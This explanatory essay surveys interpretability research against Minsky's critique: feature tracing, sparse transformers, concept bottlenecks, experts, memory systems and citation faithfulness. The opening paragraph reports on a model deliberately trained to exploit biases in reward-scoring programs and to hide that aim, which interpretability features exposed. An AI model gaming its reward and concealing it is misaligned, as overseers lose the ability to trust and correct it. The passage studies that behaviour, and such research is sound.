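Prompting is a rather unfair comparison in any case, because companies train models to follow instructions. A prompt can make a model talk about baseball but can't reveal why the model gave an answer. The more relevant practical test is whether features help people find something they didn't know to look for. Lindsey and his colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the programs that score models' answers, and to conceal this aim. One feature related to those biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance that the model would add a poem about the poem it had just written, one of its odd habits, from about 48 percent to 12 percent. This was a favorable case, since Lindsey's team already knew about the hidden aim.

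Other groups can now check such results. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a free library for finding and testing circuits, and its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion weights. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that, for a single input, a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's top predictions for the next word. For those predictions, the result partly supports Minsky and Papert's suspicion in 1969 that a successful perceptron relied on only a small part of its network. However, that part can differ from one input to the next, so the model's knowledge as a whole may still be spread widely.

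### Who can use what researchers find

These experiments show that a program outside a network can use more than the network's output. A tiny linear probe can detect whether a request is harmful with almost no errors, but somebody first has to decide what to look for and collect labeled examples. The probe's answer also has the weakness Minsky saw in the number 12, because it comes without the reasons behind it.

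Explanations of what networks do have improved less evenly. For a prompt such as the one about Dallas, researchers can identify intermediate steps and confirm them by experiment, which nobody could do for a large network in 1990. They can't yet explain most prompts satisfactorily, and even their best explanations leave out much of what happened. These explanations are far less complete than those available for a symbolic program, in which anyone can follow every step.

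None of this work gives the network new access to its knowledge. The labels and graphs are in the researchers' files, and the model's weights are unchanged. Haiku already uses its Texas features without needing a name for them. Labeling features also doesn't connect parts of a network that training left unconnected.

Haiku's account of its own arithmetic shows that it has limited access to its own computation. When Lindsey and his colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows that the model used a different one. The model had learned both to add and to describe addition, but its description didn't draw on the circuit that produced the answer.

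An explanation can still benefit a network indirectly, if people use it to correct a fault or choose better training data. Minsky wanted the system itself to examine its old hypotheses and make new ones by changing one part of them. Exchanging Texas for California shows that a trained network can have parts suitable for this. But the researchers, not the network, found and exchanged those parts, and ordinary gradient descent does not use their findings.

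## Training networks to be sparse or organized by concept

Minsky asked for a pressure toward simplification and localization, which would act while a network is still learning. Hinton and his colleagues had already applied a mild version to their family-tree network by shrinking every weight slightly after each update. Researchers have since tried much stronger measures, such as holding nearly all the weights at zero or forcing a network to compute its answers from concepts that people have named.

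### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit in such a network has too few connections to spread a concept over hundreds of other units.

Each training step starts with an ordinary gradient update. The program then keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two of the four weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, they become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. A deleted weight can return at the next step, but only if that update makes it larger than one of the kept weights. Training works better if the program removes weights gradually, so the networks start with all their weights and lose most of them over the first half of training.

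Sparsity alone doesn't show which weights a network uses for a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a channel that carries information into or out of a layer. They then kept the weights fixed and trained the switches to minimize the task error plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off outputs its average value over ordinary code, so it carries no information about the current text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

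Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the model has to close the string in `print("hello`. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first layer detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive signal favors a double mark, and a negative one favors a single mark. The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses.

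A second circuit allowed a better test, because researchers could use it to predict a mistake that nobody had seen. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. In ten tokens (words or fragments of words), one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two open brackets in forty tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The sparse model did make this mistake, and the explanation drawn from it also correctly predicted the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to be legible.

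### Small circuits can mislead

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three tasks in English and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it more than 95 percent of the time, so switching off enough nodes can evidently create a behavior as well as uncover one. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the equivalent task with "he" and "she".

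In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can solve those by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's, but the opposite rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The original model got 81 percent of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule. Yet many pruning runs found a circuit that failed on nearly all of those sentences.

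Drori concluded that the pruning method was at fault and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Drori had also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues checked the circuits they described by hand, with further experiments on individual nodes. The prediction about long lists is also hard to dismiss, because they tested it on the complete model.

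Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing any tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as an explanation only if it recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, left at most 25 percent for all other places, and applied to no more than half the text.

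In a sparse model, 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably on text not used to write the rules, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. One of OpenAI's sparse models reached 15 percent. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of the remaining nonzero weights still have no short explanation of this kind.

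### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because of hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, including scattered weights. Gao and colleagues thought that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because moving individual weights to where they are needed takes extra wiring. They expected that such models would never reach the frontier, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

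They therefore tried to use a sparse model as a guide to a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match a dense model that was already trained, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer, so that a computation can begin in one model and finish in the other. They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a four-layer network, but they show that a readable part of one network can be used to influence the behavior of another.

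Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started from a finished model instead of training a sparse one. They approximated a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between the two connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, after some further training of the nonzero values, and one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. Their circuits typically needed fewer connections than those from transcoders of equal accuracy, and fitting the matrices took less than 1 percent as much data. The method takes much less computation than sparse training, but it doesn't influence how the network learns, so it can only reorganize what training has produced.

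### Concept bottlenecks

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model, in which one part of the network turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and another part calculates the answer from those scores alone.

Suppose such a model has to recognize apples in photographs, using the concepts "round", "has a stalk" and "bigger than a plum". It adds the first two scores to twice the third and answers "apple" if the total is at least 3.5. With perfect scores, an apple gets 4, a ball 3 and a cherry 2. In a photograph of an apple taken from far away, the model's scores for the three concepts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1, so the model wrongly rejects the apple. A person who knows the apple's real size can change the third score from 0.2 to 1, which raises the total to 3.7 and corrects the answer without retraining.

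This comes close to what Minsky wanted from a representation, because the mistake is in one part, which another program can read. A program for packing fruit could use the size score without any information about apples. But the part that computes size from the pixels is an ordinary network, as opaque as before. The designers also have to choose the concepts in advance, whereas Minsky wanted a system to form new ones as it learned.

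### What a concept score can hide

Concept scores sometimes carry information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the apple model must also separate red apples from green ones, although none of its concepts is a color. It could learn to give red apples a roundness of 0.91 and green ones 0.89. If the final part calculates 100 × (roundness − 0.9), it gets +1 for red and −1 for green. Someone reading the scores would see two apples that are about equally round. If they corrected the green apple's roundness to 1, the result would rise to +10 and the model would answer "red".

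How likely concept scores are to leak extra information depends on how the model is trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three methods. In independent training, the final part of the model learns from people's concept labels, which are all zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use extra information in the decimals. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that a finished first part produces. Joint training adjusts both parts together, so an error in the answer can also change the concept scores and push extra information into them. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage occurs even with binary concepts.

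One test for leakage is to retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about any particular image, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a "label-free" design leaked strongly in such tests, while its own design showed no sign of leakage.

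Designs that give the network more room to represent each concept tend to leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for one that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. A design called ECBM scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score can mean that a model has bypassed its bottleneck.

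Some designers add a bypass on purpose, because the named concepts rarely contain everything a task requires. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that closing these side channels can substantially reduce accuracy. The apple model, for example, has no concept for color, so without leakage it would have to guess the color.

### A language model with named concepts

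Language covers far more subjects than a short list of concepts can. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion weights and a bottleneck of more than 33,000 named concepts. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace each word it generates to the prompt, to human concepts and to its training data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company built it. An automatic system labeled passages containing over a trillion tokens with concepts ranging from sports to ranked-choice ballot counting. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits its list of activations h into three parts:

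h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so each part contributes separately to a word's score. If "goal" scores 4, for example, 2.5 might come from named concepts such as soccer, 1.2 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the remainder.

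The contributions always add up exactly because the remainder is defined as h − k − u, so the total would be right even if every concept had the wrong name. The useful evidence is whether the concept scores match the labels and how small the remainder is. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a word's score that comes from concepts, but they count named and unnamed concepts together. A word that got 0.5 from named concepts and 3.5 from unnamed ones would count as 100 percent explained, although only an eighth of its score came from concepts a person could read.

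They also had to guard against leakage, in which later parts of the model come to depend on hidden information in the concept scores. Early in training, they replaced the scores with the correct labels, then let the model rely increasingly on its own scores. A penalty discouraged the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. They accept that a direction labeled "sports" could still carry information about gender, and that their guarantees don't make the whole model understandable. The module describes the activations that reach the last layer, but the layers before it remain an ordinary transformer.

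The concept module's drawbacks were fairly small. It makes up about 89 percent of a model with ten million weights but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stays the same as the rest of the model grows. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models also differed in their data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computing. They found a small loss in performance that stayed constant with scale, and the models predicted concepts more accurately as they got larger. However, the module makes up most of the smallest models in these experiments, which makes the trend look better than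 it probably is.

### Are experts Minsky's agencies?

Many of the largest language models already consist of specialized-looking parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its single block of units with many smaller blocks, the experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

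where the sum covers the selected experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight from the router. If the router selects two of 64 experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the other 62 do no work on that token. Companies adopted the design because it lets them add weights to a model without running all of them each time, and any gain in legibility is a by-product.

This design resembles Minsky's clumps of specialized agencies. He had also proposed an efficient way to connect them, based on an idea of Calvin Mooers, in which many agents that are only occasionally active share one narrow channel. The experts in a transformer share a channel of this kind, because they all read from and add to the same list of activations.

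Researchers disagree about what the experts specialize in. Some have found experts for broad subjects such as biology or programming, while others have found that routing depends mostly on the particular word. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) rejects both accounts and describes experts as specialists in narrow linguistic or semantic operations. It found them easier to interpret than the blocks of ordinary dense models, and the difference grew as routers selected a smaller share of the experts. This lends some support to Minsky's view, since the experts specialized without anyone assigning them roles.

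The boundaries between experts are still a poor guide to where knowledge is stored. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that one expert can contribute to several subjects, and examines individual neurons instead. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that many experts in different layers work together on a single function, and a claim that the mixture-of-experts design spreads knowledge even more widely. It also cites a study that reliably changed a model's behavior by switching off individual experts. These findings are compatible, because switching off one expert can disrupt a function that many experts share.

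Experts also differ from Minsky's agencies. He expected agencies to develop different internal languages, but experts in the same layer usually have identical designs. He also wanted managers that could set a failed method aside and try another, whereas the router makes a new choice for every token at every layer without checking whether the last one worked. Minsky thought the shared channel would be most useful if its separate signals represented "meaningful symbols". In a mixture-of-experts model, the signals are unlabeled numbers in superposition. A concept bottleneck has labeled signals, but only at the end of the computation.

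### Comparing the prices

| Approach | What becomes easier to read | Main cost | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | Individual units and connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Sparse factors of a finished model (Yan and colleagues) | Connections inside the replaced matrices | Some error in the copy | One matrix in a model with 27 billion weights |
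| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | The last step before each word | Labels for over a trillion tokens; 4 percent of the weights | 8 billion weights |
| Mixture of experts (*The Expert Strikes Back*) | Which blocks run on each token | None beyond the normal design | Leading commercial models |

The methods that scale well expose relatively little of the computation. Sparse training lets a person follow a simple task from input to output, but nobody has done that affordably in a large model. Steerling-8B is the largest of these models trained specifically to be legible, and it makes only a modest sacrifice for that legibility, partly because most of its layers are not directly trained to be readable.

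Minsky expected localization to help a network learn, as well as making it easier to read. In experiments at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues found that making a network of a given size sparser made it worse at predicting code. But when they enlarged the network and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became sparser, more capable and easier to interpret. The approach is impractical because training such a large, mostly empty network takes so much computing.

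## Adding an explicit memory

Designers can move some of a network's knowledge out of its weights instead of making the weights easier to read. They can put it in an explicit memory, a store of separate entries that the network looks up and that people can, at least in principle, inspect or edit.

In the 1990 essay, Minsky complained that uniform networks lacked adequate short-term memory, and he thought this left them incapable of recursion, in which a procedure calls itself before it has finished. A program can work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) by calling itself on each pair of brackets, but it has to keep the first result, 5, while it computes the second. If both calls run on the same units, the second interferes with the first or erases it. Minsky wrote that enough short-term memory would fix this, for example "a stack of temporary K-lines". A K-line, in *The Society of Mind*, records which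 agents were active at a given moment and can reactivate them later. A stack returns the most recently stored item first, so a system could save its state, finish the inner call and then resume the outer one.

Minsky also blamed this shortage for neural networks' weakness at comparing patterns and solving hard problems. To compare two patterns, a network has to store one while it processes the other. To solve a hard problem, it has to try one alternative, follow its consequences and return to the starting point without losing the results. This requires storing several partial states without mixing them up, so Minsky asked for some "Insulationism" to counterbalance connectionism.

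These remarks concern working memory, which holds temporary results and can be emptied when a task ends. The charge of opacity is mainly about lasting knowledge, such as facts and concepts. A network could have a good working memory and still store all its information about apples in its weights, so the two kinds of memory need separate tests.

### The Neural Turing Machine

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network, which they called the controller, to a memory with a fixed number of slots, each holding a list of numbers. The Neural Turing Machine reads a weighted mixture of all its slots, rather than one address at a time as an ordinary computer does, because gradient descent can only train operations that change smoothly.

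To look something up, the controller produces a list of numbers called a key, k, and a strength, β. The weight on slot i is

w(i) = exp(β·K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β·K[k, M(j)]),

where M(i) is the content of the slot and K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. This formula, called a softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The result of the read is

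r = Σ w(i)M(i).

Suppose the first two numbers in each slot identify an item and the third is a value to remember. To look up the value for the item (1, 0), the controller sends the key (1, 0, 0) with a strength of 10.

| Slot | Content | Similarity to the key | exp(10 × similarity) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0.75) | 0.80 | 2,981 | 0.9605 |
| 2 | (0, 1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
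| 3 | (0.6, 0.8, −0.75) | 0.48 | 121.5 | 0.0392 |

The read returns about (0.98, 0.03, 0.69). The controller has recovered a value of 0.69, close to the stored 0.75, although slot 3 has pulled it down a little. With a strength of 1, the weights would be 0.46, 0.21 and 0.33, and the value would be −0.06, too far from 0.75 to be useful.

Writing takes two steps. The controller produces an erase list e, with numbers between 0 and 1, and an add list a, and each slot becomes

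M(i)·[1 − w(i)e] + w(i)a.

To change the remembered value from 0.75 to 0.25 using the same weights, the controller erases only the third number and adds 0.25 there. In slot 1 the value becomes 0.75 × 0.0395 + 0.25 × 0.9605, or about 0.27. But the value in slot 3 also changes, from −0.75 to about −0.71. Sharper weights reduce this effect on other slots, but many slightly blurred writes could eventually corrupt an entry that was not meant to change.

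The controller can also move from one slot to the next, regardless of what they contain. It does this by shifting its previous weights, which blurs them if the shift is uncertain. For example, a weight of 1 on a single slot might become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three neighboring slots. The machine then sharpens the weights by raising each to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, the middle weight rises to about 0.97.

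### What the access traces showed

Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit patterns, then tested it on longer ones. It copied 50 patterns with very few mistakes. With 120, it wrongly repeated one pattern, which pushed all the later ones back a place. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, got rapidly worse beyond 20.

They then recorded which slots the machine used at each step. As the patterns came in, it wrote each one to its own slot and moved to the next. When the input ended, it jumped back to the starting slot and read the same slots in the same order. The researchers could summarize this as a short program, close to what a human programmer would write. When the task required repeating a sequence more than about ten times, the machine kept copying but no longer kept track of the number of repetitions. They suspected the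 cause was that the task gave the count as a single number, which did not generalize well beyond the range used in training. Minsky's complaint about the number 12 applies fairly well to this failure.

A trace can also help explain a mistake. In a task of predicting the next bit from the previous five, the machine made one bad prediction when it apparently confused the slots for two similar contexts, 01101 and 01111.

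Another task was harder to interpret. The machine was given a list of items, then one item again, and had to produce the item that came next in the list. The trace of which memory slots it used showed it going straight to the answer, which seemed implausible. After examining the contents of the memory, the researchers concluded that the machine had stored a compressed code for each item, then recomputed the code for the item in the question, looked it up and moved one slot along. The trace alone was therefore not enough to explain the method, which relied on codes made of numbers that the network had learned to produce.

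In 2016, Graves and a larger group at DeepMind published a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which could also free memory slots for reuse and track the order in which it wrote to them. They trained it on random graphs and tested it on a map of the London Underground. The network wrote each connection between stations to a separate slot. One read head stepped through the route instructions in the order they had arrived, while another looked up the next station by content. However, the researchers had to train a separate decoder to find out which connection each slot held.

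Both machines lost out to the transformer. *Neural Turing Machines* (2016), a later report on the copy task with the same main title, gives two reasons why the original design was difficult to use: its many steps amount to a very deep network, which made it hard to train, and each access involved the whole memory, which made it scale poorly. An attention head in a transformer reads its memory in much the same way. It compares a query with a key for every earlier position in the text, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted sum of the stored values. But it never erases or changes an earlier entry, so training can process all the positions of a known text at once, whereas a Neural Turing Machine has to go through them in order. Attention also has to search the whole memory, so training in parallel was probably the more important advantage.

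Transformers therefore have much of the working memory that Minsky asked for. Earlier entries stay intact, and a model can add new ones by writing out its intermediate results. But a network may not use this memory as a stack. The small code model that averaged over the preceding text to decide how many brackets to close had all of that text available, yet it failed on long lists that a program with a stack would have handled correctly.

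### From nearest neighbors to memory layers

Working memory does not make lasting knowledge more accessible. In 2020, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues published kNN-LM, a language model that also searches a store of examples. To predict each word, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one, checks which words followed them, and mixes the result with the network's prediction. If the network gives "Austin" a probability of 0.4, the retrieved examples give it 0.8, and the examples have a weight of one quarter, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

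A person can look up the neighbors and see where they came from, but the network still has its own knowledge in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, that such models constantly look things up whether or not the next word depends on a fact.

In the same year, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the network the passages it finds along with the question. Anyone can then replace an outdated document without retraining the model, although the old fact may remain in the weights.

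Memory layers build the memory into the network itself. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), the network searches a very large set of learned keys for the few that best match a query, and reads only the slots those keys point to. Each key combines one half from each of two lists, so two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million slots. The search starts with only 2,000 comparisons. A 12-layer model with one such memory outperformed an ordinary 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta expanded the memory to 128 billion weights. Their models outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice the computing, especially on factual tasks.

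These stores are only partly explicit. The slots are separate and the network reads just a few at a time, but the keys and values are lists of numbers that it learned. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues note in *Co-LMLM* (2026) that nobody can directly inspect or edit such a memory.

### Engram

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, gave a language model a table that it looks up using the exact words it has just read. They developed the method, called Engram, at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, the model takes the last two tokens and the last three, and converts each group into several row numbers using fixed formulas called hashes. After "Princess of Wales", for example, it reads rows for "of Wales" and for the whole phrase. There are far more possible phrases than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but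 using several hashes makes two phrases unlikely to share all their rows.

The model joins the rows into one list e and calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h·k/√d), with k = W_K e,

where h is the list of activations at that position, rescaled like k to a standard size, d is its length, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It then adds α·W_V e, with minor further processing, to its activations. If h·k/√d is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the entry gets through. If it is −2, the gate is 0.12. In a text about chocolate bars, the gate could in this way suppress an entry for "Milky Way" that the model had learned mostly from astronomy.

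Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 27 billion weights each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one of them, a table replaced 17 of the 72 experts that the router could choose from in each layer. The model with the table scored 60.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the other model. Its score was 5 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on trivia questions, although one might expect a memory to help most with recalling facts.

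The proposed explanation is that the table does some of the early layers' work. An ordinary model needs about six layers to go from interpreting "Wales" as a country, to interpreting it as part of a royal title, to identifying Diana. In the model with the table, activations at the fifth layer most closely resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the model without it. This somewhat supports Minsky's expectation that a network would learn harder things if it could keep some of its knowledge in localized form.

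When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They concluded that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. That may be too strong, because if the table helps the model recognize who "Diana, Princess of Wales" is, removing it would also cut off any facts about her that the ordinary weights contain. The researchers acknowledge that the model had never run without its table during training, which could have contributed to the drop in performance.

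Anyone can calculate from the text alone which rows the model will read, which makes the model more transparent. The rows' contribution is less clear. Each position has eight gates, and not all of them followed an interpretable pattern, so Cheng and colleagues illustrated the clearest ones.

### Changing an entry

Editing a fact in such a table is difficult because the rows belong to phrases. Suppose Alex leaves Lab M for Lab N. A question about "the employer of Alex" uses the row for "of Alex", which other questions about Alex share, while a question with different wording uses other rows. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, start by having the model write several versions of the question. They then use gradient descent to find a change in the memory's output that would make the model answer "Lab N" to all of them. Finally, they divide this change among the rows by minimizing

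‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

Here A records which rows each question uses, U contains the changes uⱼ to the rows, B contains the desired changes in output, and λⱼ is a penalty that is higher for rows the model uses often. If a question uses one rare row with penalty 0.1 and one common row with penalty 1, and the output should change by 1, the rare row changes by 0.83 and the common row by 0.08.

On CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.5 percent of the original questions and 97 percent of rewordings it had not seen. The best competing method scored 67.1 percent on the rewordings. The score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2.

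*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) uses the same kind of table to store personal facts, such as the name of a user's cardiologist. Writing a fact changes about 16 rows. Across 20 test users, storing facts this way raised the model's error on unrelated text by 0.00005 bits per byte. LoRA raised it by 1.784, more than tripling it. The comparison favors the table because the model was small, and LoRA did much less harm to the reasoning of stronger models. Li also relied on a separate adapter, shared by all users, for questions that involve a fact only indirectly.

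Both methods can change the facts stored in a model without disturbing much else, but neither makes the table readable. An editor cannot find the line about Alex and correct it, but has to run the model and calculate which numbers will produce the desired answer.

### Language models with a database

Zhao and colleagues at Cornell University built a language model, called LMLM, whose external entries are in words. Each has the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model to do the same, and used it to extract 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia. They then trained LMLM on text with the lookups written into it, minimizing

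L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎),

where the sum leaves out the tokens that came back from the database. Training therefore did nothing to make the network memorize them. When the finished model reaches a fact, it writes a query, and a program finds the closest match and inserts the value.

The model with 382 million weights wrote short biographies in which 31.9 percent of the statements were correct, compared with 14 percent for an ordinary model of the same size and training. Llama 2, with seven billion weights, reached 34 percent. In a slightly smaller model, using the database produced better biographies than RAG did, but RAG was better at filling in a missing fact, scoring 75.8 percent to the database's 58.7 percent.

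Removing a fact's entry from the memory deletes the fact. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, by deleting the entries for 5 percent of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never seen the deleted facts, and its performance on everything else was unaffected. A leading method that removes facts by further training damaged the model's other abilities.

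But a real fact, unlike an invented author who appears only in the benchmark, can turn up in thousands of sentences, and the marking program has to catch it every time. With the database disconnected, LMLM still filled in 38.5 percent of missing facts about the real world, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary model. Some factual knowledge remains in the weights, as Zhao and colleagues accept, so deleting an entry from the database doesn't guarantee that it removes the fact from the model.

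The successor, Co-LMLM, uses its activations as queries instead of writing them in words. When it reaches a fact, it searches a store of about 240 million entries for the one whose key is most similar to its current activations. The entries are still ordinary text, each linked to a source document. Feldman and colleagues found that a model with 360 million weights answered 46.5 percent of questions about lesser-known subjects in PopQA, compared with 26.6 percent for a version with written queries and 16.2 percent for an ordinary model. On SimpleQA Verified, a version trained on more text scored about the same as GPT-4o mini, a much more capable model overall. But that test is meant to measure what a model remembers, so a model with a database has an advantage.

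Feldman and colleagues also blocked the lookups and concluded from the lower scores that the facts had moved out of the weights. On PopQA the score fell to 13.5 percent, but the ordinary model, whose weights held little information about these subjects, scored only 16.2. The task of filling in missing facts gives better evidence, since the blocked model scored 27.4 percent and the ordinary one 46.3. In biographies, the blocked model was more accurate than the ordinary one, by 18.7 percent to 10.

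These databases also contain only specific facts. Zhao and colleagues deliberately store details such as the name of Napoleon's mother, and leave general knowledge, such as the fact that he had a mother, in the weights. Minsky was less concerned with such details than with reusable concepts, which are as opaque in these models as in any other network.

### What a log leaves out

Every system with an explicit memory can keep a log of the entries it reads. How much a person learns from the log depends on how the network chooses entries and what those entries contain.

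| Memory | What selects an entry | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | A learned key, or a move from the previous slot | Numbers |
| Memory layers | A learned query | Numbers |
| Engram | The last two or three tokens | Numbers |
| LMLM | A query in words | A fact in words |
| Co-LMLM | A list of activations | A fact in words, with its source |

LMLM is the easiest of these to check. If it gives the wrong birth date, a person can see whether the query was wrong, the program matched it to the wrong entry, or the entry itself was false. Co-LMLM is more accurate but harder to check. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. The log shows which entry it retrieved, but the activations that selected it are as hard to read as any others. Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that wrote its queries as ordinary questions, which people can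 read, but it was slower and less accurate.

Even a readable query doesn't show why the model looked something up at that point. Co-LMLM also often fails to look something up when it should, and the log doesn't show these missed lookups. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points.

The log also doesn't show what the network did with an entry after reading it. A network can retrieve a passage, ignore it and answer from its weights. If the passage happens to agree with the answer, the log looks the same as if the network had used it.

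### Did the cited passage determine the answer?

Many systems that use RAG cite the documents they retrieve. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. For instance, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model had answered before it found the document.

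They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They collected its answers to real questions from web users. Then they took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four tokens long, and added it without context to the end of a different document. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources. If it now cited that document for the phrase, it had probably matched words instead of using the document's information.

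The model repeated the original phrase in 63 to 70 percent of cases, and the researchers counted citations only in those cases. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else.

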